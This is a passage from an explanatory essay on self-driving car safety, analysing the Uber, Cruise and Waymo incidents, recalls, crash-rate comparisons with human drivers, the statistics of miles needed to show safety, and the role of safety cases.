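| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
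| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Each time, it treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road.

The planner then delayed braking by another second, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had designed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car only slowed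 gradually and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The NTSB's timeline allows a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how quickly the braking could increase, to keep it smooth, and this limit applied even when a person's life was at risk. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped little.

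Uber's design protected a person with hard braking only if the crash was still avoidable. The fifth rule of RSS has the same gap.

The fallback was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had recordings of its operators' behavior but rarely checked them. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one.

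After the crash, Uber changed several levels of the system. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and braked as hard as permitted even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also re-enabled the Volvo's own automatic braking system and put a second operator back in the car.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped. Its fallback was to pull over by itself rather than hand control to a person. To pull over, it moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

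The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises its finding that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision. It then classified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The software made this worse by failing to recognise that the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, and by losing track of the pedestrian once she had fallen out of the lidar's view. A side camera still showed her legs, which the software detected briefly but did not classify or track.

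Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane endangers others. The weakness was that a single classification decided whether the car pulled over or stayed put. A car that wrongly pulls over can drag someone along the road, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes by wrongly staying put. If people's safety comes before traffic flow, the car should stay still unless the software can confirm that nobody is near the wheels. In this case, a pedestrian the software had been tracking had just disappeared in front of the car, which could have been a good reason for a monitor to keep it still.

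Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports the company's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision. An engineer could have found the problem much sooner by asking what the car would do if a person were underneath it.

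### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The rule protects children who may cross the road from behind the bus, where approaching drivers can't see them. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

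A rulebook is meant to settle this kind of conflict between rules, but the software wrongly gave making way for a vehicle priority over staying stopped for children. The feature was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The new version changed the predictions that decided when each rule applied, so an inspector who had read only the priorities might have seen no difference between it and the old one.

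Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. It filed the recall on 10 December. In the filing, Waymo doesn't mention its onboard validation layer, which is supposed to check trajectories against traffic laws, so it is unclear whether that layer lacked the school-bus rule, misread the scene or was not yet in these cars.

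The published counts differ because Waymo counted citations that it had linked to this one defect, while Austin's school district counted violations. The district's total rose from 19 in a November letter to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
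| Waymo | Citations linked to the defect | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations | Up to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations | Up to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations | Not specified | 6 |

The district said that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, as Quartz's *waymo has a school bus problem* reports. Some of those five may have involved cars without the fix, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. A missing fix can't explain the violations after that date.

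Waymo reported that the defect caused no collisions and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability is a second layer of protection, but the law requires drivers to stop because avoiding a child at the last moment may not work. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

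### After the recall

One of the later violations had a different immediate trigger, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

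The November fix changed the order of two rules, but in this case the rule never applied because a person had wrongly told the software that the signals were inactive. A constraint can fail whenever the software relies on a wrong judgment about whether its condition holds. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or by keeping the car stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Either precaution would sometimes delay traffic behind a bus that had finished loading.

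Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. But the rule against passing a stopped school bus has no exception for drivers who are better than average, so a comparison with humans doesn't show whether the car obeys it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts this at almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. NHTSA said that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. The agency has not published the total number of incidents because it treats the figure as confidential, according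 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

If most of the incidents came after the fix, the cars were still passing stopped buses, but the fix could still have made this less frequent. The defective software was on the road for only about two months before the fix was complete. Suppose there were ten incidents a month in that period and three a month over the next nine months of school. The rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 27 of the 47 incidents would have come after the fix. To judge the fix, the public would need the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

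Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Neither agency has determined why the later incidents happened. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, until 2027 or early 2028.

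### Keeping the car away from the problem

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times until it had a more thorough fix for cars passing buses, but Waymo refused. The pause would have been a route-level constraint, and it would have worked even if nobody had understood why the cars were passing the buses.

Waymo did accept limits of this kind in two other recalls in 2026. In the first, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather. In the second, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. According to a later NHTSA notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed new software. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis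 due to software glitch* (2026) reports that this recall covered almost 4,000 vehicles, after cars drove into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

In the construction zones, the software failed to recognise that the road was closed, and a ban on entering closed roads can't work if the software doesn't detect the closure. The notice describes what the cars did on the flooded roads but doesn't explain why they drove on after slowing down.

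The restrictions reduce Waymo's business and the trips available to passengers, but they don't depend on perception recognising the hazard in time. Companies seem to choose restrictions when they lack a permanent fix. Waymo restricted its service when it had none, but kept driving at school times when it believed it had one.

### A child from behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, according to NHTSA. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries.

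NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution for the place and time. The NTSB is also investigating and has not determined a cause. The crash may not have involved a software error. RSS requires a car to allow for a hidden pedestrian coming out, but only at a pedestrian speed that counts as reasonable, so a car could follow the rule and still hit a child who ran out faster. If the investigators decide that the car should have been driving more slowly, they will in effect be asking cars to allow for running children near schools at drop-off time.

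### Crash rates compared with human drivers

When critics point to cases like these, Waymo answers with its crash statistics. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the same result as a 92% reduction, along with Waymo's figures of 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with a serious injury. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers had in the same cities.

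These differences are large. Pedestrian crashes fell by more than crashes overall, which is evidence against the ethical worry that Waymo made its passengers safer by shifting risk onto people outside the car.

Waymo calculated the figures itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison, because the human average includes the worst drivers and people driving older cars with worse brakes. Companies must also report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report minor ones. A raw comparison would therefore make humans look safer than they are, so analysts have to estimate the missing crashes. If their estimate is too high, Waymo's cars will look safer than they are compared with human drivers.

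None of these objections plausibly turns a 92% reduction into an increase. If the estimate of human crashes were twice the true figure, the reduction would still be 84%. The objections matter more for claims that the cars meet a higher standard, such as Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

Waymo's safety record was still improving as of October 2026, though with caveats, according to *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026).

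### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are so rare. In the United States, about 1.09 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. If a fleet has the same death rate, the chance that it drives M hundred million miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−1.09 × M)

This falls to 5% when 1.09 × M is about 3, so M is about 2.75. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the national average. Waymo's 200 million miles would not have been enough even if nobody had died in them.

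Every death raises the requirement, including one in a crash that another driver caused, because the national rate counts those too.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

A safe fleet can easily fail the first test. A fleet with half the national death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe as average would have at least one death in about a quarter of such tests. The miles needed for a convincing result therefore depend on how safe the fleet is, which nobody knows in advance.

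The national death rate is also a questionable standard for a robotaxi because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets. If the human death rate on the streets where the robotaxis drive were half the national rate, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers there.

Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. If a type of crash is 20 times as common as a road death, about 14 million miles without one would be enough. This is why the comparisons for injuries are already convincing while those for deaths are not. Predicting deaths from injuries assumes that the cars prevent both to a similar extent, but a car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

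All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but the total combines many software versions, and the school-bus defect appeared with a single release. Restarting the count with every release would solve this statistically, but no version would stay on the road long enough to collect the data needed.

### What an average leaves out

The school-bus defect led to 12 citations but no collisions, so it had no measurable effect on Waymo's crash or injury statistics. Waymo's statement about its pedestrian crash record and the school district's complaint about rule violations can therefore both be correct.

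A better measure is how often the car obeys a rule when the rule applies. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violations. Miles driven on streets without school buses don't count toward this total, so a company could drive tens of millions of miles on summer nights without learning whether its cars obey the rule.

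Smaller groups raise a similar problem. Suppose one road death in 40 is a cyclist's. A fleet would then need 11 billion miles without a cyclist's death to show that it is no worse for cyclists than average. Injury figures for cyclists are more informative, but they combine riders on wide avenues with riders on narrow roads with oncoming traffic. A car that passes cyclists too closely on narrow roads could have a good overall record with cyclists if it rarely meets them there.

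Developers could record a car's speed and its distance from the cyclist each time it overtakes one. A few thousand passes would provide useful evidence. A regulator could then compare the results between streets and software versions to see whether cyclists get less space so that passengers arrive sooner.

### What a safety case adds

Crash statistics can be used as evidence in the safety case that the UN rules require. But the safety case must also break down the overall claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk into smaller claims that an inspector can check, including claims about situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered.

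The table applies this approach to school buses. The claims and the evidence are illustrative, while the last column describes what happened.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else takes priority over staying stopped | A review or proof of the planner's priorities | Making way for a priority vehicle did |
| A new release does not change this behaviour | The same bus scenarios, repeated before every release | The August 2025 release changed it |
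| A remote assistant's mistake cannot release the car | Tests with deliberately wrong answers | In January 2026 a wrong answer did |
| The company quickly notices violations | Counts per encounter, with a limit that triggers action | Waymo identified the first one itself, and found the cause in October |

A single violation can disprove one of these claims even if nobody is hurt and the crash rate doesn't change. The claims also show where a fix is needed. Changing the planner's priorities addresses the first row but not the third.

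The same exercise would have exposed the weak point in Uber's argument for holding back the brakes in Tempe, which assumed that an operator would be watching the road. The company had little evidence for that assumption. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, including a process for assessing risks before they cause a crash.

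A manufacturer writes its own safety case and has a strong interest in the conclusion. An inspector may check only that every claim has a document attached, not whether the document proves the claim. A safety case also covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. One for Cruise's pull-over routine could have contained excellent evidence that the car reached the kerb smoothly and without hitting other traffic, but omitted the possibility of a person under the car.
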